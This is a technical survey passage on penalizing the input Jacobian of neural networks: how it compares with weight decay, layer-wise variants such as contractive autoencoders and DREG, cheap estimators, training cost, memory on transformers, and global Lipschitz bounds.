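They tested the method by training a denoiser that never saw a clean image. On ImageNet photographs with heavy noise, it reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 23.10 decibels (higher is better), against 23.37 for the same architecture trained on pairs of noisy and clean images and 21.26 for BM3D, a classical method. At one test image, the singular values of its Jacobian fell off faster than those of the ordinary denoiser, as the theory predicts. A denoiser has as many outputs as inputs, so low rank restricts its Jacobian. Penalizing the nuclear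 norm adds less for a ten-class classifier, whose Jacobian already has rank ten or less.

### Why the penalty is not weight decay

The Jacobian penalty is the same as weight decay in a model with a single linear layer, but the two differ once a second linear layer is added. With $z = W_2W_1x$, the Jacobian penalty is $\|W_2W_1\|_F^2$, while weight decay is $\|W_1\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2$. Multiplying $W_1$ by ten and dividing $W_2$ by ten changes weight decay but not the Jacobian penalty. If training finds the pair of matrices with the smallest weight decay for a given product, each singular value of the product is split evenly between the two matrices, and weight decay equals twice the nuclear norm of the Jacobian. Weight decay in this network therefore favours a low-rank Jacobian, while the Jacobian penalty shrinks each singular value in proportion to its size.

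Nonlinear units widen the gap between the Jacobian penalty and weight decay. In a ReLU network, the weights into a unit that is off at every training example have no effect on the Jacobian penalty, but weight decay still shrinks them. Varga and colleagues point out that the product of the layers' weight norms is an upper bound on the norm of the Jacobian. Small weights therefore guarantee a small Jacobian, but the Jacobian can also be small when the weights are large.

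The bound can be very loose. Sokolić and colleagues give the example of a layer with $M$ inputs and $M$ outputs whose weight matrix has perpendicular rows of length one. Such a layer only rotates or reflects its input, so its spectral norm is 1, but its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{M}$. With a thousand units per layer, each layer multiplies the Frobenius bound by about 32 without stretching its input.

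Some architectures rescale the rows of each weight matrix to a fixed length, so weight decay cannot shrink them. The norm of the Jacobian can still vary in these networks, so a penalty on it can still have an effect. Sokolić and colleagues trained such networks on MNIST without any penalty. As they made the networks deeper and wider, the product of the weight norms grew, but the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian on the training set fell.

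Varga and colleagues observed an interaction between weight decay and a gradient penalty, though they penalized the gradient of the loss rather than the Jacobian of the outputs. Without weight decay, a larger gradient penalty made the final weights smaller, but with weight decay it made them larger, up to the point where accuracy collapsed. This increase would be hard to explain if the gradient penalty were just a form of weight decay.

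### Biases and jumps in ReLU networks

The Jacobian penalty gives ReLU biases no gradient, and it jumps when a unit switches on or off. For example, the network $f(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, 3x + b)$ has one input and two hidden units. At the training example $x = 1$ with $b = -2.9$, both units are on, the slope is 1 + 3 = 4, and the penalty is 16. With $b = -3.1$, the second unit is off, the slope is 1, and the penalty is 1, though the output has only changed from 1.1 to 1.0. The whole drop in the penalty happens at $b = -3$, and on either side of that point its derivative with respect to $b$ is zero. Gradient descent on the penalty alone would therefore not lower $b$ from $-2.9$, even though a slight decrease would reduce the penalty.

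Training can still switch off the second unit at this example without moving the bias. The penalty has a derivative with respect to the weight 3, so the updates reduce that weight, and the unit switches off once the weight drops below 2.9. Varga and colleagues speculate that training copes with the jumps because a single update rarely changes many units at once.

A penalty on the probabilities does give the biases a signal, because the softmax factor depends on the logits themselves.

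### Penalties on each layer

The Jacobian of a deep network is the product of the Jacobians of its layers. Penalizing each layer's Jacobian separately takes less computation than penalizing the product. This approach began with single-layer networks.

Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, applied it to autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the input into a list of features, and a decoder, which tries to reconstruct the input from them. Their contractive autoencoder adds the squared Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian to the reconstruction error. For an encoder $h = s(Wx + b)$ with sigmoid units, *Contractive De-noising Auto-encoder* (2013) writes this norm out as

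$$\|J_h(x)\|_F^2 = \sum_j \big(h_j(1-h_j)\big)^2 \sum_i W_{ji}^2 .$$

The first factor is the squared slope of the sigmoid and the second is the squared length of the unit's weight vector. The network can reduce either one. Moving a unit's output from 0.5 to 0.95 divides the first factor by about 28 without changing the length of the weight vector.

Both routes appear in the results of Rifai and colleagues. On MNIST, the contractive autoencoder's average Jacobian norm was 24 times smaller than a plain autoencoder's and about 7 times smaller than that of an autoencoder with weight decay. About 86 per cent of the contractive autoencoder's units were saturated, with outputs below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with 13 per cent under weight decay. But an autoencoder trained to remove Gaussian noise reached nearly the same Jacobian norm with only 18 per cent of its units saturated.

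Rifai and colleagues then used each encoder to initialize a digit classifier. The test error was 1.14 per cent with the contractive encoder, 1.68 per cent with the weight-decay encoder and 1.78 per cent with the plain one. Across all six methods, a smaller Jacobian norm went with a lower error in every case but one. Results from six models on one dataset cannot establish that the smaller norm caused the lower error, though the contractive autoencoder also did best on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10.

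Two things keep the encoder from shrinking its features to nothing. First, the decoder reconstructs the input from these features, so the encoder has to stay sensitive along the directions in which the data vary. Rifai and colleagues found that the encoder's Jacobian had only a few large singular values, even though the Frobenius penalty alone does not favour low rank. Second, the encoder and decoder share one weight matrix. With separate matrices, the encoder could divide its features by ten and the decoder could multiply them by ten, which would lower the penalty without changing what the features represent.

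*A Generative Process for Sampling Contractive Auto-Encoders* (2012) describes building a deeper network by training one contractive auto-encoder, then training another on its output. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) applied the contractive penalty to classifiers and trained all the layers together. They wanted to penalize the Jacobian of the whole network, but this took too much computation, so they penalized the sum of the layers' Jacobian norms instead. On MNIST, this penalty raised the average distortion needed to fool a small fully connected network from 0.084 to 0.107, but also raised its error on clean digits from 1.8 to 2.3 per cent. In another network, adding Gaussian noise to every layer during training did almost as well, giving a distortion of 0.099, compared with 0.102 for the penalty, at the same clean error.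 Gu and Rigazio warn that their substitute limits the network's capacity and may not lead to the same solution as the original penalty.

A network's Jacobian is the product of its layers' Jacobians, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so layers with small Jacobians always give a network with a small Jacobian. But a network can also have a small Jacobian when some of its layers have large ones, because one layer can amplify a direction that the next layer shrinks or discards. This may be necessary, for instance to separate two similar classes before a later layer compresses everything else.

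Depth makes the difference larger. Suppose the product of ten linear layers must equal the example Jacobian. The layer-wise penalty is smallest when each singular value $\sigma$ is split evenly across the layers, so that every layer stretches by $\sigma^{1/10}$ and the squared norms add up to $10\,\sigma^{1/5}$. The singular value 2.30 then contributes 11.8 to the layer-wise penalty, and 1.30 contributes 10.5. In the penalty on the overall Jacobian they contribute 5.30 and 1.70. The layer-wise sum depends mostly on how many directions get through the network and very little on how much each is stretched, which is one way to understand the loss of capacity.

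For large networks, Sokolić and colleagues compromise by picking one network output at random at each layer and penalizing its gradient with respect to that layer's input. This takes one extra gradient per training example. Each layer's gradient depends on how that layer and later ones scale their inputs, but not on the scaling in earlier layers. If the first layer multiplies its input by ten and the second divides by ten, the gradients are 1 and 0.1, so the penalty misses the first layer's amplification. Reversing the order gives gradients of 1 and 10, and the penalty is large.

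### The evidence from DREG

In *DREG*, published in June 2026, Rowan Martnishn returns to the layer's own Jacobian. The penalty is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_i \phi'\big(z_i^{(\ell)}\big)^2\,\big\|W_i^{(\ell)}\big\|_2^2,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers it covers, $z_i^{(\ell)}$ is the input to unit $i$ of layer $\ell$ and $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function. This is the contractive autoencoder's formula, averaged over the layers of a classifier and extended to any activation function. It needs only quantities from the forward pass, so there is no double backpropagation through the whole network.

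The paper's main contribution is the size of its test. Martnishn trained 960 networks, one for each combination of four activation functions, six methods, eight datasets and five random seeds. The datasets included digits, heartbeat recordings, written reviews, wine ratings and census records. Two of them had artificial noise in the labels or inputs. Martnishn compared the Jacobian penalty with dropout (switching off random units during training), spectral normalization (limiting the spectral norm of each weight matrix), weight decay, the loss-gradient penalty and no regularization.

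DREG had the highest average accuracy, but the whole field was close:

| Method | Average test accuracy (%) | p-value against DREG |
|---|---|---|
| DREG | 76.70 | – |
| Dropout | 76.55 | 0.19 |
| Spectral normalization | 76.43 | 0.18 |
| Weight decay | 76.37 | 0.031 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 76.36 | 0.003 |
| None | 76.27 | below 0.001 |

The p-values come from 32 pairs of averages, one for each activation function and dataset. These pairs are not independent, because each dataset contributes four of them, and the result for weight decay would no longer be significant after a standard correction for five comparisons. More than half of DREG's total advantage comes from one dataset, the digits with 40 per cent of their labels corrupted, where it beat the average of the other methods by 1.29 percentage points. On the other seven datasets the difference ranged from −0.02 to 0.44 points.

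The averages do not support Martnishn's conclusion that layer-wise methods as a group outperform the rest. On clean data, spectral normalization, the other layer-wise method besides DREG, scored 77.11 per cent, below the 77.39 per cent of networks with no regularization. Martnishn's claim that DREG helps most when data are scarce fits the results on the digits and the wine ratings but not on the Yelp reviews, where DREG brought no gain with 5,600 training examples.

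The comparison with the loss-gradient penalty is also hard to interpret. DREG used a fixed weight of about 0.003 everywhere, but Martnishn does not report the weights of the other penalties. The missing weights matter because Varga and colleagues found that the loss-gradient penalty was the most sensitive to its weight.

All the networks were small, with two or three fully connected hidden layers. Martnishn suggests that DREG could help large transformer models because it did well with GELU, the activation function many of them use, but the study trained no transformers. Such models contain skip connections, which add a block's input directly to its output. The block's Jacobian is then the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of the computed part, and a penalty that shrank the whole sum would counteract the skip connection. Martnishn proposes penalizing only the computed part and leaves testing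 this to future work.

The DREG study does not include a penalty on the full Jacobian in its comparisons. Its 960 runs therefore do not show how much accuracy a network loses when layer-wise penalties replace the full one, a question Gu and Rigazio raised in 2014.

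## Cheaper estimates and the cost of training

Researchers turned to layer-wise penalties because the full Jacobian takes too long to compute. But a penalty needs only the Jacobian's norm, which one or two extra passes through the network are enough to estimate.

### One backward pass per output

Automatic differentiation works backwards from a single number, so to differentiate several logits at once, one first weights them by a vector $u$ and adds them up. A backward pass from this sum to the input gives $J^\top u$. With three logits, $u = (1, 0, 0)$ gives the first row of the Jacobian. Each further row takes a new $u$ and another backward pass, so the exact penalty takes $C$ passes for a network with $C$ outputs. This is ten passes for MNIST or CIFAR-10 and a thousand for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

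Automatic differentiation can also run forwards, taking one direction $t$ of input change and computing the resulting change $Jt$ in all the logits. This produces the Jacobian one column at a time, which is less efficient for images because each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, while the dataset has only ten classes.

Etmann counts the work for a network of $L$ layers in multiplications by a layer's weights, forwards or backwards. Ordinary training takes $L$ of them forwards and $L - 1$ backwards, since it can stop just before the input. The penalties add the following, where the random projection is the estimate described below:

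| Training objective | Multiplications | 10 layers, 10 classes | 10 layers, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | $2L-1$ | 19 | 19 |
| With loss-gradient penalty | $4L-1$ | 39 | 39 |
| With one random projection | $5L-2$ | 48 | 48 |
| With exact Jacobian penalty | $2L-1+C(3L-1)$ | 309 | 29,019 |

The loss-gradient penalty requires the least computation of the three because ordinary training can reuse its first backward pass. A random projection of the logits requires the same $4L - 1$ products in a ReLU network, where the curvature terms vanish and a whole pass is no longer needed. These counts exclude the products that form the weight gradients, so they are only a rough guide to running time.

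Etmann also found a shortcut for computing the exact penalty in ReLU networks. These networks have no curvature terms, so the last pass is linear and can be run once on the summed contributions of all the classes instead of $C$ times. This saves almost a third of the multiplications and takes about as much memory as one double backpropagation. With a thousand classes, though, the total number of multiplications is still about a thousand times that of ordinary training.

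### Random projections

The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared lengths of $J^\top v$ over any $C$ perpendicular unit vectors $v$ in output space, not only the coordinate vectors that pick out the rows of $J$. In the example with rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), multiplying the vectors (2, 2, 1)/3, (−2, 1, 2)/3 and (1, −2, 2)/3 by $J^\top$ gives (1, 1), (−2, 1) and (0, 0). Their squared lengths are 2, 5 and 0, which add up to 7, as do the rows' squared lengths of 4, 1 and 2.

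Now pick one of the three vectors at random. On average its squared length is a third of 7, so three times that length is an estimate of the norm that is right on average. The possible estimates are 6, 15 and 0. A vector $v$ drawn uniformly from the unit sphere works the same way, because it is equally likely to be any member of a randomly rotated set of perpendicular vectors. This gives the identity that Hoffman and colleagues use:

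$$\|J\|_F^2 = C\;\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J^\top v\|_2^2 .$$

Varga and colleagues have a shorter and more general proof. Let $r$ be any random vector for which the average of $rr^\top$ is the identity matrix. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J^\top r\|_2^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(J^\top\, \mathbb{E}[rr^\top]\, J\big) = \mathrm{tr}(J^\top J) = \|J\|_F^2 .$$

The condition holds when $r$ is a vector of independent standard normal values, a random unit vector multiplied by $\sqrt{C}$, or $\sqrt{C}$ times a one-hot vector for a class chosen at random. For any $r$, $J^\top r$ is the input gradient of the scalar $r^\top z$, so one backward pass computes it.

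Hoffman and colleagues include the factor $C$ in their identity and algorithm but omit it from the sampling formula printed between the two. An implementation that followed the formula would apply a tenth of the intended penalty with ten classes and a thousandth of it on ImageNet. Varga and colleagues are similarly inconsistent: one of their definitions divides the random vector by $\sqrt{C}$, but their printed code does not. Before copying a penalty weight from either paper, it is worth checking which scaling goes with it.

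For a batch of $B$ examples, the algorithm of Hoffman and colleagues runs as follows:

1. For each example $i$, draw $C$ standard normal values and divide them by their overall length, which gives a random unit vector $v_i$.
2. Run the batch through the network and compute the single number $s = \sum_i v_i^\top z_i$.
3. Differentiate $s$ with respect to all the inputs in one backward pass. The part belonging to input $i$ is $g_i = J(x_i)^\top v_i$.
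4. Compute the estimate $R = \frac{C}{B}\sum_i \|g_i\|_2^2$.
5. Add $\frac{\lambda}{2}R$ to the ordinary loss and differentiate the total with respect to the weights.

To use several projections per example, one repeats the procedure with new vectors and averages the estimates. Step 3 relies on each example's logits depending only on its own input. Batch normalization breaks this assumption because it rescales every unit by its statistics over the batch, so $g_i$ also includes the effect of input $i$ on the other examples' logits.

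Hoffman and colleagues also derive a formula for the exact penalty's derivatives with respect to the weights that needs no random vectors. They derive it only for fully connected networks. For each example, it uses a matrix per layer, while the random projection uses a vector.

### How noisy the estimate is

The variance of the estimate depends on the squared singular values of the Jacobian. Call them $\mu_k$, and add zeros until there are $C$ of them. In suitable coordinates, the estimate from a unit-sphere vector is $C\sum_k \mu_k v_k^2$. For such a vector the average of $v_k^4$ is $3/(C(C+2))$, and for two different coordinates the average of $v_k^2 v_l^2$ is a third of that. Substituting these averages gives the formula that Hoffman and colleagues reach by integrating over rotations:

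$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{2C}{C+2}\sum_k \mu_k^2 \;-\; \frac{2}{C+2}\Big(\sum_k \mu_k\Big)^2 .$$

The example has squared singular values of 5.30 and 1.70. Their sum is 7 and the sum of their squares is 31, so the variance is 1.2 × 31 − 0.4 × 49 = 17.6. The standard deviation is 4.2, a relative error of about 60 per cent.

Since $\sum \mu_k^2$ can never exceed $(\sum \mu_k)^2$, the variance divided by the squared mean is at most

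$$\frac{2(C-1)}{C+2}.$$

The estimate reaches this limit when the Jacobian has only one non-zero singular value. It is exact when all $C$ singular values are equal, because every direction then gives the same result. The limit is 0.8 for three classes, 1.5 for ten and almost 2 for a thousand. The relative error of a single projection is at most the square root of the limit, which is about 122 per cent for ten classes and 141 per cent for a thousand, whatever the size or depth of the network.

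A Gaussian vector gives a noisier estimate, with variance $2\sum_k \mu_k^2$. In the example this is 62, which makes the relative error 112 per cent. The extra noise comes from the vector's random length, which doesn't depend on the Jacobian. The length varies relatively little when there are many classes, so the two methods become almost equivalent. Even with ten classes, Varga and colleagues saw no difference between them in practice.

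Selecting one class at random gives estimates of 12, 3 and 6 in the example, with a variance of only 14. But the variance is high if one class has most of the slope. With ten classes and all the slope in a single logit, nine estimates in ten would be zero, and the relative variance would be 9.

These errors are less serious in training, which averages the estimates over a batch. With 100 examples and a separate random vector for each, an error of 60 per cent falls to 6 per cent. Three projections per example would lower it to about 3.5 per cent. These figures assume that the examples have similar Jacobian norms. If one example supplies most of the total, its error remains in the average.

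The cancellation also depends on the vectors being independent. The code printed in Varga and colleagues' paper draws one Gaussian vector and uses it for the whole batch. The estimate is still right on average, but if every input in the batch had the example Jacobian, the relative error would stay at 112 per cent, while separate vectors would reduce it to 11 per cent.

These figures describe the value of the penalty, but training uses its derivative with respect to the weights. The estimate's derivative is also correct on average, though the formula does not give its variance. Hoffman and colleagues tested the effect on training with a small convolutional network on MNIST, using batches of 100. Over five runs, one projection, three projections and the exact penalty gave nearly the same Jacobian norm and test accuracy.

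### Finite differences

Random projections still need double backpropagation. Finlay and Oberman, in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoid it for the loss-gradient penalty by measuring the slope from two values of the loss. Let $d$ be the input gradient divided by its length, and let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the loss rises when the input moves a short distance $h$ along $d$. Then

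$$\|\nabla_x \ell\|_2^2 \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{h^2} .$$

The method computes $d$ with one backward pass and then treats it as a constant. It evaluates the loss again at $x + hd$ and differentiates the right-hand side with respect to the weights by ordinary backpropagation. Finlay and Oberman set the step size $h$ to 0.01. If that step is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, each value changes by about a twentieth of one grey level.

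The same approach works for other norms. Replacing $d$ with the signs of the gradient's entries, divided by the square root of the number of inputs, gives the square of the sum of the entries' absolute values, up to a constant factor. Finlay and Oberman use this version against attacks that limit the change to each pixel separately.

In the one-unit tanh network worked through earlier, the exact penalty is 2.113. A step of 0.01 raises the loss from 0.4271 to 0.4417, a slope of 1.459, and the estimate is 2.129. Most of the discrepancy comes from the curvature of the loss. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, then

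$$\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h} \approx \|\nabla_x\ell\|_2 + \frac{h}{2}\,d^\top H d .$$

Finlay and Oberman consider this error a benefit, because the estimate also penalizes a gradient that grows quickly along $d$. However, the estimate covers only that direction, and the error makes the penalty smaller where the loss curves downwards. In the tanh example, the effect is less than one per cent at $h = 0.01$.

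The step is more useful in ReLU networks, where it smooths jumps in the penalty. In the earlier network $\max(0, x) + \max(0, 3x + b)$, the exact penalty at $x = 1$ jumps from 1 to 16 as $b$ passes −3, and it gives the bias no training signal. If the output is treated as the loss and the step goes to $x = 1.01$, then for $b$ between −3.03 and −3 the second unit is off at the start of the step and on at the end. Over that range, the estimate rises continuously from 1 to 16, passing 12.25 at $b = -3.005$, so training can reduce it by lowering $b$. The smoothing helps only with units close enough to their threshold to switch within the step.

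Finlay and Oberman report that finite differences were about 10 per cent faster than double backpropagation on networks for MNIST and about 50 per cent faster for CIFAR-10. A likely explanation is that software libraries have highly optimized code for first derivatives and slower code for second ones. Finite differences don't reduce the number of multiplications, since by Etmann's count two forward passes and the matching backward passes take at least as many as the $4L - 1$ of double backpropagation.

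### Input noise as a derivative penalty

Adding random noise to the training inputs is even simpler and requires no extra passes. In 1995 Christopher Bishop showed that, under certain conditions, this noise acts like a derivative penalty. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues give the derivation in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* (2011).

Let the noise $\varepsilon$ have independent entries with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and expand the loss around the clean input:

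$$\ell(x+\varepsilon) \approx \ell(x) + \varepsilon^\top\nabla_x\ell + \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon .$$

Averaged over the noise, the middle term vanishes because the mean is zero. In the last term the products of different coordinates vanish because the entries are independent, which leaves $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$. For the squared error $\ell = \|f(x)-y\|_2^2$, working out the second derivatives gives

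$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(x+\varepsilon) \approx \ell(x) + \sigma^2\|J\|_F^2 + \sigma^2\sum_c (f_c - y_c)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_c ,$$

where $H_c$ contains the second derivatives of output $c$. The middle term is the Jacobian penalty, with the noise variance as its weight.

Bishop argues that the last term can be dropped because, with unlimited data, the best network outputs the average target at each input, so the errors $f_c - y_c$ cancel out. With a finite training set, they may not cancel. Rifai and colleagues point out that the term can be negative, in which case the noise may encourage strong curvature.

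The tanh network shows how large the error-times-curvature term can be. The squared slope of its output is 2.47. With a target of 0, the term is −1.34, so noise penalizes the network less than half as much as the derivative penalty would. With a target of 2, the term is +1.56, and noise penalizes the network about 1.6 times as much as the derivative penalty would. The equivalence also requires noise weak enough for the expansion to hold, and new noise each time an example is used, so that training averages over it.

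Finlay and Oberman treat training with Gaussian noise as equivalent to a squared gradient penalty. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss the resemblance is looser. Repeating the calculation with that loss gives

$$\mathrm{tr}\,H = \sum_c p_c\,\Big\|\nabla_x z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k\Big\|_2^2 + \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_c .$$

In a ReLU network, the second sum is zero unless the noise switches a unit on or off. The first sum is the loss-gradient penalty averaged over all possible labels, each weighted by the probability the network gives it. For the example Jacobian, the first sum is 1.43 at logits of (2, 1, 0) and 0.19 when the probabilities reach (0.97, 0.02, 0.01). The penalty from noise therefore shrinks as the network's predictions become more confident. On a correctly classified example, it shrinks roughly in proportion to the remaining error, more slowly than the loss-gradient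 penalty does.

To avoid the unwanted term, Rifai and colleagues compute the ordinary loss on the clean input and add noise only to the input of the Jacobian penalty. On average, this adds a penalty on the squared second derivatives, so the Jacobian stays small a little further from each example. Their approximation ignores a term with third derivatives, which can also be positive or negative.

### Comparing outputs with and without noise

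Noise can also estimate the Jacobian norm itself. Instead of measuring the loss on a noisy input, Scarvelis and Solomon measure how far the noise moves the output:

$$\|J\|_F^2 \approx \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\varepsilon)-f(x)\|_2^2 .$$

This is the noise identity from the first section, solved for the norm. The formula contains no label, so it avoids the problematic product of error and curvature. Here $\sigma$ sets only the distance over which the network is compared, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, whereas noisy training ties the two together.

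Scarvelis and Solomon's proof shows that if the network's second derivatives are bounded, the error before division by $\sigma^2$ is of order $\sigma^3$. After division it is of order $\sigma$, so it vanishes as the noise gets weaker. They state the error before division only as order $\sigma^2$, which, taken literally, would leave an error that never shrinks after division.

For very weak noise, the variance of a single draw is $2\sum_k\mu_k^2$, the same as for a Gaussian projection of the logits. It is 62 in the example, and the squared relative error is again never more than 2. The limit does not depend on the number of inputs, so one random direction can be this informative even with thousands of input coordinates.

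Each draw takes one more forward pass, followed by ordinary backpropagation through both outputs. Scarvelis and Solomon need two such comparisons because their nuclear-norm penalty measures two blocks of the network separately. They used ten draws per step on a test problem with a known solution and one draw for denoising photographs. On the test problem, the learned function had slightly blurred edges, and a run took about 45 minutes on one V100 graphics processor, compared with about two hours for penalizing the nuclear norm directly. The function had only one output, so the nuclear norm of its Jacobian was the length of its gradient, and the timing comparison did not involve the large Jacobian that the method was designed to avoid.

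### Measured training times

Hoffman and colleagues timed random projections. Finlay and Oberman timed finite differences and, on the same CIFAR-10 network, adversarial training that used seven steps to construct each altered image.

| Method | Network and data | Hardware | Time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random projection | LeNet, MNIST | one GP100 | 1.3 |
| Random projection | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | not stated | about 2 |
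| Finite differences | ResNeXt-34, CIFAR-10 | one GTX 1080 Ti | 2.5 |
| Adversarial training | ResNeXt-34, CIFAR-10 | one GTX 1080 Ti | 5.3 to 5.9 |
| Finite differences | ResNet-50, ImageNet | four consumer GPUs | 1.6 to 1.7 |

Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 network took 2.1 hours to train without a penalty, about 5.2 hours with one, and 10.8 to 12.1 hours with adversarial training. Their ImageNet network took 20.3 hours without a penalty and 32.6 to 33.9 hours with one. That is an increase of 61 to 67 per cent, though they describe it as 50 per cent.

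The factor of 1.3 for LeNet is well below the 2.5 that Etmann's count suggests. LeNet is tiny, so much of each step probably goes to overheads that the penalty does not lengthen, such as loading data. The factor of 2 for ResNet-18 is a better guide for larger networks. The table shows that neither finite differences nor random projections multiplies training time by the number of classes, so both are practical on ImageNet. Which method is faster is unclear, because the two groups used different networks and penalized different derivatives.

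### Memory

Ordinary training stores each layer's activations until the backward pass has used them. Double backpropagation must also store the intermediate results of its first backward pass. Etmann treats it as a network of twice the depth, which suggests that it needs roughly twice the storage. Finite differences and noise comparisons also need extra storage because they keep the activations of two forward passes. If the penalty is a sum over examples, training can save memory by using smaller batches and summing the gradients over several of them, though this is somewhat slower.

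The exact Jacobian takes far more memory and computation. For a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph, the matrix has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns and takes up about 600 megabytes at four bytes per entry. A batch of 256 images, the size Hoffman and colleagues used, would need about 154 gigabytes for the Jacobians alone. Computing one row at a time avoids storing the whole matrix but still takes 1,000 passes.

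### Transformers and fused attention

Transformers add a difficulty in their attention layers, which compare every token, such as a piece of a word or a patch of an image, with every other. With $N$ tokens, each attention head produces an $N \times N$ table of scores. Fused attention code, such as FlashAttention, computes the scores in small tiles and discards them as it goes, so the whole table never has to fit in memory.

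Attention code that avoids storing the full table of scores comes with a hand-written backward pass. Automatic differentiation cannot differentiate that pass unless someone writes the second derivative as well. The usual fallback is ordinary attention, which stores the table. For four sequences of 32,768 tokens and 12 heads, one layer's scores take up 96 gibibytes at two bytes each, more than an 80-gigabyte A100 can hold.

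*FlashBoB* (2026) adds a tiled routine for the second backward pass and leaves the forward pass and the first backward pass to PyTorch's fused code. With the same four sequences, the new routine used 6.6 GiB of memory on an A100. An earlier routine, FlashBack, also avoids storing the table.

At the same sequence length, a complete second-order training step for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, used 125 GiB of memory on a newer B200 processor, mostly for activations outside the attention layers. These experiments measured second-order optimizers, which use second derivatives with respect to the weights, so the total may differ for a smoothness penalty. The attention figure should apply more closely, because double backpropagation performs the same operation in each attention layer.

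*Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) adds forward-mode derivatives to FlashAttention. It rebuilds the attention weights one tile at a time from saved results and computes how the layer's output changes along a chosen direction, which in that work is a change in the model's weights. The same rule could carry an input direction $t$ through the layer to give $Jt$, the quantity that Tangent Prop penalizes. Training on such a penalty would also require the derivative of $Jt$ with respect to the model's weights.

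Neither paper trains a transformer with a penalty on its input derivatives, so the compute needed to do so at scale has to be inferred. Computing the exact Jacobian is clearly impractical for language models. GPT-2 produces a logit for each of 50,257 possible tokens at up to 1,024 positions, or about 51 million outputs for a full-length sequence. Tokens are discrete, so the input derivative also has to be taken with respect to their embeddings, the vectors that represent them.

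Finite differences and noise comparisons work with existing fused attention because they use only first derivatives, but they are sensitive to rounding error. Large transformers often train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 0.25 and 0.5 are about 0.002 apart. In the tanh example, the finite-difference step raised the loss by 0.0146, only seven or eight times that spacing, so rounding could change the estimated slope by more than ten per cent. Computing the loss at higher precision does not fully solve the problem if earlier layers have already rounded the difference away. A larger step makes the difference easier to measure but moves the estimate further from the derivative at the training example.

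## A penalty at the data against a bound everywhere

All the penalties described so far measure a derivative at or near a training example, so they don't limit how steep the network is elsewhere. A global Lipschitz constraint limits steepness everywhere by keeping the network's Lipschitz constant at or below a chosen value.

### Capping each layer

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, as Khromov and Singh note, so no known method is practical for large networks. Designers usually constrain the layers instead. For example, they can divide each weight matrix by its largest singular value whenever that value exceeds 1. Activation functions such as ReLU and tanh never push two values further apart, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound for the whole network:

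$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\le\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \|W_\ell\|_2 .$$

If every norm is at most 1, their product is also at most 1. This guarantee does not depend on any data, so it holds at test images, random noise and inputs that an attacker designs. If the logits are (2, 1, 0) and the Lipschitz constant is at most 1, no input change shorter than about 0.71 can change the prediction, a certificate that a penalty does not give.

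The cap also takes little computation. Power iteration on the weight matrices needs no backward pass to the input, and its computation does not grow with the number of classes the way the computation for an exact Jacobian penalty does.

The drawback is that the cap also applies where fitting the data requires a steep network. Suppose two training images of different classes lie 0.5 apart and the Lipschitz constant is 1. Their logit vectors can then be at most 0.5 apart, so in a two-class problem the average cross-entropy loss on the pair cannot fall below 0.53, compared with 0.69 for guessing. A penalty would let the network become steep between the two images if that lowered the loss enough.

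The product of norms can also be far larger than the true constant. Take two linear layers with weight matrices

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Together the two layers return the input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of their norms is 100. Ten such pairs in a row still return the input unchanged, but the product is $10^{20}$. The product would equal the true constant only if the direction each layer stretches most were also the direction the next layer stretches most, which is not the case here.

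ReLU units add to the gap. The function $|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$ is never steeper than 1, but its two weight matrices each have norm $\sqrt{2}$, so the product of the norms is 2. The product counts both hidden units as active, though they are never active together.

Khromov and Singh cite a proof that standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant when their inputs can be arbitrarily large. To bound a transformer's Lipschitz constant, a designer must therefore change the attention layer or restrict its inputs. A penalty at the data is well defined without either change.

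### Forty orders of magnitude

Khromov and Singh estimated the Lipschitz constant of ordinary networks from below and above. Their lower estimate is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian at any training example, and their upper estimate is the product of layer norms. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, they measured the lower estimate on 200,000 ImageNet images. The two estimates differed by about 40 orders of magnitude, and the upper one was already around $10^{27}$ before training. A certificate based on the product would be worthless, even though the gap averages only a factor of about six per layer.

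The true value seems to lie much closer to the lower estimate. Khromov and Singh trained a small ReLU network on points in a square, where they could check the whole input region. The lower estimate was 135.8, the upper estimate was 389.1, and the largest norm at a million densely sampled points was 144.2.

No one can sample the space of photographs that densely, so Khromov and Singh tested points between the training images for a smaller ImageNet network, ResNet-18. They formed a million weighted averages of the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms. The norms at these averages were higher than at ordinary training images, but by less than a factor of two. In smaller experiments, images altered by an attacker and images from outside the training distribution raised the lower estimate only slightly. Khromov and Singh suggest that networks are steepest near the boundary between classes,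 and that this boundary passes close to the training examples.

These results seem to conflict with those of Novak and colleagues, who found much lower Jacobian norms near the training images than far from them. This may be partly because they measured the Jacobian of the probabilities, which is small wherever the network is confident, as it usually is on its training examples.

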